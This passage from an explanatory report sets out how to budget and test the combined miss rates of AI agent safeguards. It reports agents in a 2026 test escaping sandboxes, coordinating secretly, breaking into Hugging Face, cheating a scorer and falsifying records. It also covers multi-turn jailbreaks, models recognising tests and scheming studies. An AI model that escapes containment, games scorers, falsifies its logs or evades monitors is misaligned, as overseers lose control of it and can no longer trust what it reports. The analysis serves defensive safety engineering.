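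The limit applies to the safeguards as a group. If their failures were independent, a filter that misses 1 action in 10 and a monitor that misses 1 in 20 would together miss 1 in 200 and just meet the limit, but such failures often aren't independent.

The aviation rule helps to close a loophole in the budget, which allows weaker safeguards when tests show fewer out-of-scope actions. Suppose the developer retrains the agent, and tests now show these actions in only 0.005% of tasks. The formula then gives 2 actions instead of 200, so the safeguards could miss half of them without exceeding the budget. If the true rate was still 0.5%, safeguards that weak would let through about 100 actions and cause about one serious harm, which is 100 times the budget. The developer should therefore keep 1 in 200 as the upper limit on misses, even if the measured rate of the weakness improves. If the rate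 gets worse, the limit has to be lowered, for example to 1 in 400 if the rate is 1% of tasks.

### How the limit changes with scale and severity

The table keeps the budget at 0.01 and the rate of out-of-scope actions at 0.5%.

| Tasks | Serious harm per missed action | Expected harms without safeguards | Most the safeguards may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1% | 0.2 | 1 in 20 |
| 40,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 1 in 20 |
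| 40,000 | 1% | 2 | 1 in 200 |
| 40,000 | 10% | 20 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 400,000 | 1% | 20 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 400,000 | 10% | 200 | 1 in 20,000 |

Safeguards that are good enough for a pilot can easily become inadequate when the deployment expands. If the developer admits ten times as many customers, safeguards that miss 1 action in 200 are no longer good enough, even though neither they nor the model has changed. Connecting the agent to a more dangerous tool can have the same effect by making each missed action more likely to cause serious harm.

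The budget should also depend on the severity of the harm. A budget of 0.01 might be reasonable if the worst credible harm is the loss of one customer's records, but not if it is a death. In the FAA's guidance, the allowed probability falls by a factor of 100 with each step from major to hazardous to catastrophic failures. A developer could similarly set a separate budget for each level of severity. If the example agent could also cause a much worse harm, with a budget of 0.0001 and a probability of 1 in 1,000 per missed action, that rarer harm would set the requirement for the safeguards, which could miss only 1 action in 2,000.

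### Per task, per year and per deployment

How much harm a limit of 0.01 allows depends on whether it applies to the whole deployment, each task or each year. For the whole 90-day deployment, it works out at one serious harm in 4 million tasks. If someone read it as a limit per task, it would allow 400 serious harms over the deployment, and the agent would pass without any safeguards. If they read it as a limit per year, the limit for the 90 days would be only about 0.0025, and the safeguards could miss no more than about 1 action in 800.

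If the developer renews the deployment every 90 days with a new budget of 0.01, the budgets add up to about 0.04 expected serious harms a year, four times what anyone originally approved. This is easy to miss because each renewal looks the same as the first. The developer should therefore either set an annual limit as well or count each renewal against the original budget.

A limit per task has the opposite weakness, because it never restricts growth. An agent that causes one serious harm in 4 million tasks would still meet the limit at 40 million tasks a year, when it would be expected to cause ten serious harms a year. Limits per task are useful for comparing two versions of an agent, while limits on the whole deployment are useful for deciding whether to run it.

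Mixing units can also make a safeguard look better than it is. IEC 61508 has one scale for devices that a plant needs at most once a year, and a system that misses 1 action in 200 would reach level 2 on it. The example agent's safeguards face more than two out-of-scope actions a day, so the standard's hourly scale applies instead. They would miss about one action in the 2,160 hours of the deployment. The hourly limit for level 1, the lowest level, is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, so they would exceed it by a factor of about 46. The developer therefore can't describe the safeguards as "level 2", but this doesn't make the limit of 1 in 200 wrong, since only 1 missed action in 100 causes serious harm.

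### Dividing a budget among models and developers

A developer with several products needs a limit on the total harm from all of them. If it allows 0.01 expected serious harms in total over 90 days and runs five deployments like the example agent, an equal share for each is 0.002. The safeguards on each agent may then miss at most 1 action in 1,000.

Dividing the acceptable risk equally among products is simple but often wasteful. A developer might give a larger share to a product that helps people more, or to one whose risk is harder to reduce, provided that the total stays the same. It should also reserve some of the total for products it hasn't released yet. Otherwise each new product will require either raising the total or cutting another product's share, and raising the total will usually be easier to agree on.

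Ordinary operations also contribute to the total probability of harm. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of distributing updates to a global service, and cite the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed computers around the world in 2024. If the developer leaves such risks out of its total, it will allow too much risk from its models' behaviour.

No one divides a total allowance for harm among AI developers. Ten companies that each allow 0.01 serious harms would together allow 0.1, and an eleventh would add its own share without consulting them. Aviation hasn't fully solved this problem either. The FAA aims for no catastrophic failures on any airliner, but it checks each aircraft type separately, and the total risk grows with the amount of flying. But aviation does have a regulator that applies the same standard to every manufacturer and can tighten it.

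Instead of a fixed risk budget, AI companies often use *marginal risk*, which is the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that the baseline might be human performance, the company's previous model, a competitor's model or an earlier state of the world. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each comparison looks acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. For example, if each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth successor could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original. A fixed budget prevents this because it doesn't change when a competitor releases a riskier model.

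### The dispute over numbers

There is no agreed number for the acceptable probability of serious harm from an AI system. The thresholds in company frameworks and California's law, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, define how large a harm must be but not how likely it may be. The two numerical limits that xAI published in 2025 applied to test scores, not the probability of harm. Ziosi and colleagues list acceptance criteria tied to actual harms as an open problem.

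Most companies use *capability thresholds*, which require particular safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. A *risk threshold* instead specifies how much risk is too much. For instance, a company might prohibit a model from adding more than a given number of percentage points to the probability of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. It therefore advises companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

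This advice is sensible for terrorist misuse, where a company can test a model's knowledge but has little basis for estimating how many people will try to misuse it. It works less well for a known weakness. A model's capabilities don't determine whether it stays within its scope, and a capability threshold is the same whether the agent can delete a customer's records or only read them. Ziosi and colleagues make the related criticism that capability thresholds mostly measure whether harm is possible and often neglect the circumstances that affect how likely it is.

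The main objection to numerical limits is that they give false precision. The example agent's developer can cap the number of tasks and measure the rate of out-of-scope actions in tests. But the 1% chance that a missed action causes serious harm may be little better than a guess. If the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the limit on the safeguards could be anywhere from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2,000. A company under pressure to release could choose an estimate low enough to pass, and the result would look more scientific than admitting that the true figure is unknown.

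Bloomfield and Rushby add a further difficulty by separating how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in that assessment. Suppose the developer is 95% confident that its safeguards miss no more than 1 action in 200, but thinks there is a 5% chance that they miss 1 in 10. The expected number of serious harms is then

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0195,

which is almost twice the budget. More than half of the risk comes from the possibility that the assessment is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby think that random testing and similar methods give very low confidence in machine-learning systems, so this problem may be worse in practice than in the example.

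A verbal standard depends on the same guesses but leaves them unstated. A reviewer who calls the example agent's risk "low" must still make assumptions about the number of tasks, the rate of the weakness, the safeguards and the damage. Another reviewer could agree that the risk is "low" while assuming ten times as much damage per action, and neither would notice the difference. If they had to write down 1% and 10%, they would see what they disagreed about and could look for evidence. Until they found some, they could set the limit at the cautious end of the range, 1 in 2,000.

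The reply is convincing for a deployment like the example agent's, which involves many similar tasks over a fixed period. The developer can cap one input, measure two others and give a range for the fourth. The reply is much less convincing for a rare catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, because nearly every input would be a guess. For that kind of harm, capability thresholds and written arguments are probably a better basis for the decision, and rough numbers can help the developer find out which assumptions matter most.

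Aviation's experience also suggests that a limit can be useful even if it is based on rough estimates. The Concorde calculation assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures, which nobody had counted. The FAA has kept the resulting figure because aircraft designed using it and the related rules have been acceptably safe in service. AI agents have no comparable record yet, so a developer should treat any limit it sets now as provisional.

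No calculation can justify the budget of 0.01. Bloomfield and Rushby describe tolerable risk as a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. HSE's approach grew out of a public inquiry into nuclear safety. People also accept more risk from some technologies than from others. They seem to tolerate deaths on the road more than deaths in the air, and Bloomfield and Rushby report one judgement that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than those caused by human drivers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think that regulators should ultimately set risk thresholds for AI. Until regulators do, a developer has to choose its own figure and should publish it with its unit, the reasons for it and the name of the person who approved it.

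## Estimating how likely the safeguards are to fail together

In the example, where all the numbers are invented, the developer can release the agent only if the safeguards together miss at most 1 in 200 out-of-scope actions. Suppose the developer has improved the filter that checks each action before it runs, so that the filter and the monitor now each miss 5% of out-of-scope actions. Whether the pair meets the limit depends on how often both miss the same action, which testing each one separately doesn't show.

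### From independence to the worst case

The probability that both safeguards miss an action is

P(the filter misses) × P(the monitor misses, given that the filter has missed).

This formula always holds. Developers often simplify it by using the monitor's overall miss rate as the second factor. That is correct only if the failures are *independent*, meaning that the monitor misses the same share of the actions that got past the filter as of the others. The result is then 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The agent would cause two serious harms on average without safeguards, so the expected number with them is 0.005, half the budget of 0.01.

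But a well-disguised action may get past both safeguards. At worst, the monitor misses everything the filter misses, and they fail together 5% of the time. A group of safeguards can't all fail together more often than any one of them fails, so the smallest single miss rate is always an upper limit on the joint rate. For the example agent, this limit gives 0.1 expected harms, ten times the budget.

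Engineers often use the *beta-factor model* to choose a value between these extremes. Karl Fleming developed it for nuclear reactors in the 1970s. It assumes that a share β of each safeguard's misses comes from a common cause that defeats both, and that the remaining misses are independent. If each safeguard misses with probability *p*, the joint rate is

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

| Assumption | Both safeguards miss | Expected serious harms |
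|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.25% | 0.005 |
| β = 5.5% | 0.50% | 0.010 |
| β = 10% | 0.70% | 0.014 |
| Upper limit | 5% | 0.1 |

The agent is over budget if β is above about 5.5%, meaning that more than about 1 in 18 of each safeguard's misses has a common cause. For hardware, IEC 61508 includes a scoring method that gives β values of up to about 10%, depending on how well the designers have separated the components. AI developers have no comparable method, and a value from the hardware range could be above or below 5.5%.

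More safeguards don't help if the same cause defeats them all. With β at 10%, the common cause alone makes all the safeguards miss together in 0.5% of cases. That is the entire joint miss rate allowed, however many safeguards the developer has.

### Why separately built safeguards fail on the same cases

The simplest common cause of failure is a shared component. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) gives the example of a building whose alarms, cameras and digital locks all run on one power supply.

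A shared specification is harder to notice. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from failing to check the system against its safety requirements. The accidents they discuss came from requirements that overlooked a hazard. In the Boeing 737 crashes, for example, the design didn't deal with a fault in a single sensor. Two teams given the same incomplete list of forbidden actions will likewise build safeguards with the same gap.

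Separately built systems can fail together even when the specification is sound. In an experiment published by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986, students at two American universities worked separately to write 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million inputs.

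Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst got more than 99% of the inputs right. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as we would expect if the versions failed independently, and eight versions failed on two of those inputs. Some students had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that affected the same awkward inputs.

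The experiment used students and one small problem, and supporters of the technique objected that the teams hadn't followed proper rules for keeping their designs diverse. Combining several versions still helped, though less than it would have if they had failed independently. The result doesn't provide a value of β for other systems, but it is good evidence that using separate teams doesn't guarantee independent failures.

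Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already shown in 1985 how this can happen without any shared mistake. Let θ be the probability that a newly built safeguard misses a particular action, and let it vary from one action to another. If two teams build their safeguards independently by the same method, the probability that both miss a randomly chosen action is

(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the ordinary product of the miss rates. The variance is zero only if every action is equally hard to catch, so in practice the joint failure rate is higher than this product. Suppose 90% of actions are easy to catch and 10% are hard, and each safeguard misses 1% of the easy ones and 41% of the hard ones. The average miss rate is still 5%, but the joint rate is 1.69%, nearly seven times the rate under independence. The expected number of harms from the example agent would then be about 0.034.

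Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods and so may find different actions hard. The variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose one tenth of the actions are hard for the filter and a different tenth are hard for the monitor, with the same rates as before. The joint rate falls to 0.09%, which is lower than if the two failed independently.

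A developer should therefore look for safeguards with different hard cases. A plausible excuse may fool an AI monitor that reads an agent's explanations. An excuse has no effect on a network block, but the block can't stop the agent from deleting files inside the sandbox. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar approach in critical systems, where engineers who can't be sure of one component add a "guard" that they can check much more thoroughly. In 2024 they found no mention of diversity or defence in depth in the corporate and national AI frameworks they examined. The frameworks relied on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby criticise because it makes the model its own safeguard.

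### Shared errors among AI models

Many filters and monitors are themselves language models, so they may make the same errors as the agent they check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another set of 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set, compared with about 13% by chance. On the second set, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

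More accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Replacing a monitor with a more accurate model from another company may therefore reduce the number of misses but make the remaining ones more similar to the agent's errors.

These percentages describe what two models answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they aren't values of β. Kim and colleagues also ran a test closer to a monitor's job, in which one model marked another's answers. The marking model tended to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company.

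*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors limit voting. Models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A developer that uses several monitors can stop an action whenever any of them flags it, instead of following the majority. This catches problems that only one monitor detects, but each extra monitor adds false alarms that interrupt legitimate work.

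The design of a test can exaggerate shared errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. Within a single model, such patterns appeared only when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or a set of worked examples in the prompt. Anyone measuring shared errors should vary these conditions. In deployment, though, a shared prompt could cause real shared failures, since two monitors with the same instructions may overlook the same things.

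Training methods can share weaknesses too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven methods for making models behave as intended against seven conditions that could make a method fail. Three of the methods are inexpensive to add to current training: having people rate the model's answers, having an AI system rate them, and using a weaker model to supply the training labels for a stronger one. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including the model only pretending to be aligned during training.

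Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It is based on argument and covers whether a method could fail under each condition, but not how often, so it can't be used to estimate β either. Their advice on research priorities still applies to choosing safeguards. They would often favour a method with different weaknesses over a more reliable one with the same weaknesses. For the example agent, adding a second safeguard that misses 10% of actions independently of the filter gives a joint failure rate of 0.5%. A more reliable safeguard that misses only 5%, but shares a tenth of its misses with the filter, gives 0.7%.

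### Adversaries who look for the gap

All these calculations assume that failures are accidental. OscarD objects that an intelligent adversary can probe every layer and aim at the weakest point of each, so one very strong layer may be worth more than many weak ones. Researchers at FAR.AI have shown that attackers can defeat layered filters one layer at a time. In the Eckhardt and Lee example, an attacker who always chose the hard actions would get past both safeguards about 17% of the time, ten times the average rate, which no estimate of β from accidental failures would predict.

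OscarD also gives two replies. Layers that need different methods of attack make the attacker do more work, and a layer that doesn't stop an attack may still delay and reveal it, which gives the defender time to respond. The second reply holds only if the defender responds effectively.

The objection holds for jailbreaks and prompt injection, where attackers can keep trying and share what works. For those weaknesses, a developer should measure how much effort it takes to beat all the safeguards rather than multiply average miss rates. The calculation is more useful for the example agent, whose out-of-scope actions are side effects of trying to finish its tasks. But an agent that meets an obstacle may search for a way around it, and then it behaves much like an attacker.

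### How the safeguards failed in the Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 grew out of such a search. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities. Tens of thousands of agents worked in sandboxes meant to isolate them from one another and the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them nevertheless set up a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to join the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

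In the incident described in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), several safeguards failed, some of them from a common cause. The sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and many of them used the same login for it. OpenAI had included the service partly to reduce direct contact with the internet. The agents used it to leave each other messages, then exploited vulnerabilities in it to get online. Separating the agents from one another and separating them from the internet were nominally two safeguards, but both depended on this service.

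OpenAI was better at detecting its agents' behavior than at responding to it. OpenAI's report says that around 26 May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised service offline. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July after making repairs, and the next day the agents found another way to communicate. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect its own models with the breach until 20 July.

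Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. An alert that staff dismiss counts as a miss, so a developer that measures only how often its monitor raises an alarm will underestimate the joint miss rate. OpenAI misjudged what the model could do, which may explain both the loose network rules and the decision to let the run continue. If so, the misjudgement was another common cause of the safeguards' failure.

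The agents themselves were far from independent, so their refusals couldn't be counted as separate safeguards. About 95% of those involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was out of scope. Tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved were a common trigger. They made up 22% of the test's tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded improvised communication between agents.

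For a deployment like the example agent's, this affects the worst outcome more than the average number of harms. If harms come in groups of ten, a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a group uses the same budget of 0.01 expected harms as a 1 in 100 chance of a single harm. A developer that could cope with one harm but not ten should therefore also limit how many copies run at once and what they can share.

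An agent may also weaken its monitor while it exceeds its scope. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of the agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. These falsifications were small experiments, and the agents meant to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, and in some of them the agents tried to hide what they had done.

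The investigation had a shared weakness of its own, because it relied on one of the models involved in the attack. There were too many transcripts for people to read, so the investigators used that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse them. They report that it often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing without question. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators caught some of the errors by checking samples themselves and expect that others remain. A developer whose monitor comes from the same family as its agent should expect similar errors.

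OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its products would have detected the behaviour. It had switched off its cyber filters for the test, and the agents ran without its usual instructions or automatic reviewer. When it later replayed some of the agents' runs, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. In a separate test, the instructions and software used in the product cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI calls them preliminary, and the outside investigators had agreed not to assess the safeguards. The incident is therefore better evidence about containment during testing than about OpenAI's products.

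OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs several overlapping and independent controls. To check whether its safeguards are independent, a developer can list what each one depends on, including its login, its network, its model and the people who answer its alarms. Anything listed under two safeguards could cause both to fail together.

### What testing can show

The most direct evidence comes from running all the safeguards together on out-of-scope actions and counting joint misses. If the joint miss rate were *m*, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent actions would be

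(1 − *m*)ⁿ.

95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than the limit requires this probability to be 5% or less when *m* equals the limit. The table shows how many actions are needed to meet this condition, and how many ordinary tasks the example agent would have to do to produce them if 0.5% of its tasks go out of scope.

| Most the safeguards may miss | Actions needed with no joint miss | Tasks at the natural rate |
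|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | about 60 | about 12,000 |
| 1 in 200 | about 600 | about 120,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | about 6,000 | about 1.2 million |
| 1 in 20,000 | about 60,000 | about 12 million |

Confirming that the example agent meets its limit would take about 120,000 tasks, three times as many as in the whole deployment. A single joint miss would raise the number of actions required from 600 to about 950.

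Staging makes a test with 600 actions feasible, but staged actions are useful evidence only if they resemble the ones the agent would really take. If the staff write 30 scripts and make 20 small variations of each, the test may provide little more evidence than 30 actions would. The safest course is to start with actions the agent has taken on its own and add staged ones for situations it hasn't yet met.

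Even good safeguards may fail this test. If the example agent's filter and monitor were independent, their joint miss rate would be 0.25%, well within the limit, but they would have only a 22% chance of getting through 600 actions without a joint miss. The test is also too small to measure β accurately. The expected number of joint misses in 600 actions is 1.5 if β is zero and 4.2 if β is 10%. With a β of 10%, the developer would see two or fewer joint misses about a fifth of the time, and might wrongly conclude that the failures were independent.

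The same problem arises on a much larger scale in aviation. Ricky Butler and George Finelli pointed out in 1993 that testing can't confirm failure rates as low as regulators want for aircraft software. A rate of one in a billion per hour implies one failure in about 114,000 years of operation, so even testing a thousand copies at once would take more than a century. They also rejected building several versions and multiplying their failure rates, because confirming that the versions fail independently would take just as much testing.

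In the same year, Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that if a system has run for some time without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, it has only about a 1 in 2 chance of running for as long again without failing. By the same reasoning, after 600 clean actions the example agent would still have about a 1 in 4 chance of at least one joint miss among the 200 out-of-scope actions in its deployment. That risk is tolerable only because 99 in 100 of those misses cause no serious harm.

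Other evidence, such as a careful review of the design, can reduce the amount of testing needed. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) proposed a *conservative Bayesian* method for using it. Reviewers state only the belief they are prepared to defend, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose they are 90% confident that the example agent's safeguards jointly miss no more than 1 action in 400. The method then assumes a 10% chance that the safeguards miss every action, so the expected joint miss rate is about 10%.

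Later versions of the method add test results. Safeguards that miss everything would fail the first test, so a short series of clean tests rules out the most extreme possibilities. After 60 clean actions, the worst assumption that still fits the reviewers' belief gives an expected rate of about 0.3%, which is below the limit of 0.5%. Sixty actions is a tenth of the testing that the table requires, but the result limits only the average rate and doesn't provide 95% confidence. The reduction in testing depends almost entirely on the reviewers' 90% figure, so the result is worthless if they chose that figure because the launch was a week away.

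Confidence in a whole safety case is even harder to achieve. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of an argument about cyber misuse that has seven components. Being 95% confident in its conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in every component. That figure comes from multiplying the seven confidences, which assumes that the claims are independent. Adding up the doubts gives nearly the same answer without that assumption, since seven doubts of 0.7% come to about 5%. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help. But arguments, like safeguards, can fail together, and two that rely on the same test results can both be wrong for the same reason.

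### Testing safeguards separately and combining the results

Testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, particularly when the attackers are people. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* summarises an example safety case for safeguards against misuse, which AISI wrote with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. In it, a hypothetical developer asks testers to attack each part of its defences separately and estimates how much effort each part requires from them. The developer then combines the results to estimate how much the safeguards as a whole would slow down a malicious user.

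The developer feeds this estimate into an *uplift model*, together with tests of the AI system's dangerous capabilities and an analysis of who might misuse it. The uplift model estimates how far the extra effort would discourage real misuse and how much risk would remain. The developer can then compare that risk with a level it set in advance.

For misuse, measuring the effort needed to defeat a safeguard works better than measuring a fixed miss rate, because it accounts for attackers who keep trying. But combining the measurements still requires an assumption about how the safeguards are related. Suppose testers take 20 hours to get past a filter and 30 hours to avoid the system that bans suspicious accounts. Adding these to get 50 hours assumes that nothing they learn from the first helps with the second. If one trick defeats both, an attacker may need only 30 hours, the time for the harder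 of the two. The cautious estimate is therefore 30 hours until somebody has tested both together.

Staff can check the assumption with a smaller test by trying the second safeguard only on what got past the first. The example agent's filter misses 5% of out-of-scope actions, so the monitor can miss at most 10% of those to keep the joint rate within 1 in 200. If the monitor catches every action in a representative sample of 29 that the filter missed, staff can be about 95% confident that it meets this requirement, provided that the filter's 5% miss rate is accurate. A sample of only the filter's most obvious mistakes would make the monitor look better than it is.

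AISI's hypothetical developer keeps measuring the risk during deployment, for example by paying people who report new jailbreaks, and updates the combined estimate. If the estimate becomes unacceptable, the developer strengthens the safeguards or changes the deployment.

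## Allowing for failure rates that change

The calculations for the example agent, whose numbers are all invented, assume that its failure rates are fixed. They are valid only if the agent still fails on day 90 at the same rates as in the tests.

For many machines this is a sensible assumption. In a large batch of pumps, the badly made ones fail early and the worn ones fail late, and in between the failure rate is low and nearly flat. An engineer who runs each new pump for a few weeks before installing it, and replaces it before it wears out, can describe the flat period with a single rate λ. The probability that a pump fails within *T* hours is then

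1 − exp(−λ*T*).

The pumps' failure rate stays flat because the same physical causes keep acting at the same speed and one pump's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail. Neither is true of a deployed AI model. Its attackers, users, tools and safeguards change even when its weights stay the same for months, and a person who finds a way to make one copy fail can often make every copy fail. Statisticians call a rate that changes over time *non-stationary*.

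### Why the rate moves after release

Attackers adapt, sometimes within a single conversation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco attacked 15 commercial models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker rephrased refused requests, adopted a persona or gradually worked up to the harmful request. Attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single prompts and 73% of the time in conversations. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the rate rose from a few per cent to nearly 25%. But Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did fairly badly on single prompts and had the lowest rate in conversations, about 8%. Because the difference varies so much between models, a developer that has tested only single prompts can't use a standard multiplier to estimate its model's failure rate in conversations.

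Attackers also learn from one another. FAR.AI found 63 of its universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and 18 of those against Gemini 3.1 Pro by randomly combining published techniques without human guidance.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) records how long its experts need to find a jailbreak, and these records are probably the best public evidence of how developers are coping with jailbreaks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that experts needed 40 times as long to jailbreak the later one for requests about biological misuse. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. In 2026, AISI's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British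 lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

The improvement is uneven across types of request and across companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk, the head of AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, said companies had concentrated on a subset of dangerous requests. His team could still jailbreak models for other dangerous requests in about 10 minutes. Jailbreaking the latest models took from 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the company.

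These figures suggest that new safeguards are getting harder to break, at least where companies have invested in them. They don't show that a model becomes safer while it is in use. They measure how long an expert takes to find a jailbreak, but somebody who copies it from a forum needs almost no time. Six hours is also short compared with a 90-day deployment. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. For anyone who has such a jailbreak, the failure rate jumps from low to nearly 100%.

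Developers bring the rate down again by patching. AISI passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an A100, a common AI chip, to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, testing continues during deployment. A patch is most reliable against the attack that prompted it, and variants may still work. The rate for a deployed model can therefore fall and jump repeatedly, and an average over the whole period may not match the rate in any particular week.

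Users can change the failure rate without meaning any harm. In a case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them. The rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose the example agent goes out of scope in 0.1% of routine tasks and 4.1% of difficult ones, and 10% of its tasks are difficult. Its average rate is then 0.5%. If customers come to trust it and the difficult share rises to 30%, the average rises to 1.3%. With safeguards that miss 0.25% of these actions, the expected number of serious harms over 90 days rises from 0.005 to 0.013, which is over the budget, even though the agent itself has not changed.

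Deployed AI systems often change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* distinguishes the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were in use in different products under the same name. An update can also weaken a safeguard. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted which high-risk requests it refuses. Settings can affect failure rates too. In Cisco's tests, switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks in conversation by more than 40 percentage points, from 88%, so a customer who switches it off to save money gets a much less safe product.

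Finally, people learn to get more out of the same model by improving its prompts and its *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools and divides its work into steps. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised average success on a set of programming tasks by almost 40% over a basic one, though the gap has since narrowed. Help Net Security reports that AISI also warns that better scaffolding, a larger budget or human steering might improve its Zero Energy results. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. If an agent exceeds its scope, more of its out-of-scope actions succeed as it becomes more skilled.

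### The gap between tests and use

Before release, a developer estimates the failure rate mostly from test results, so the rate may change on the first day of use. One reason is that models increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI found that its models from o3 onwards reasoned more about scoring and oversight, in games as well as in safety tests, as reinforcement learning improved their capabilities.

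This makes improvements hard to interpret. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. The share of tests in which it withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4%. But OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that the result may have been affected by the model getting better at recognizing tests. If none of the improvement carried over to real use, a developer that put 0.4% into its risk budget would underestimate the rate by a factor of more than 30. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so that a newer model with the same score as an older one may be worse.

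A test can also overstate how often a model will fail in real use. On 3 November 2026 two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published a comparison of how six models treated warnings in a safety test and in similar real sessions with the coding agent Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real sessions.

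What the models thought the test measured seems to have mattered more. When a model guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% when it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection. In the second case, it presumably took the warning for a planted instruction and ignored it. The researchers matched tests to real sessions only approximately, and six models are a small sample. Still, the study undermines the common view that test results are always too favourable. A developer can't double its measured failure rate and call the result cautious, because it may not know the direction of the error.

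According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, but the test was less reliable for predicting their failure rates. The post compares three kinds of evidence, and the table shows what each can contribute to an estimate of the failure rate.

| Evidence | What it is good for | Why it may give the wrong rate |
|---|---|---|
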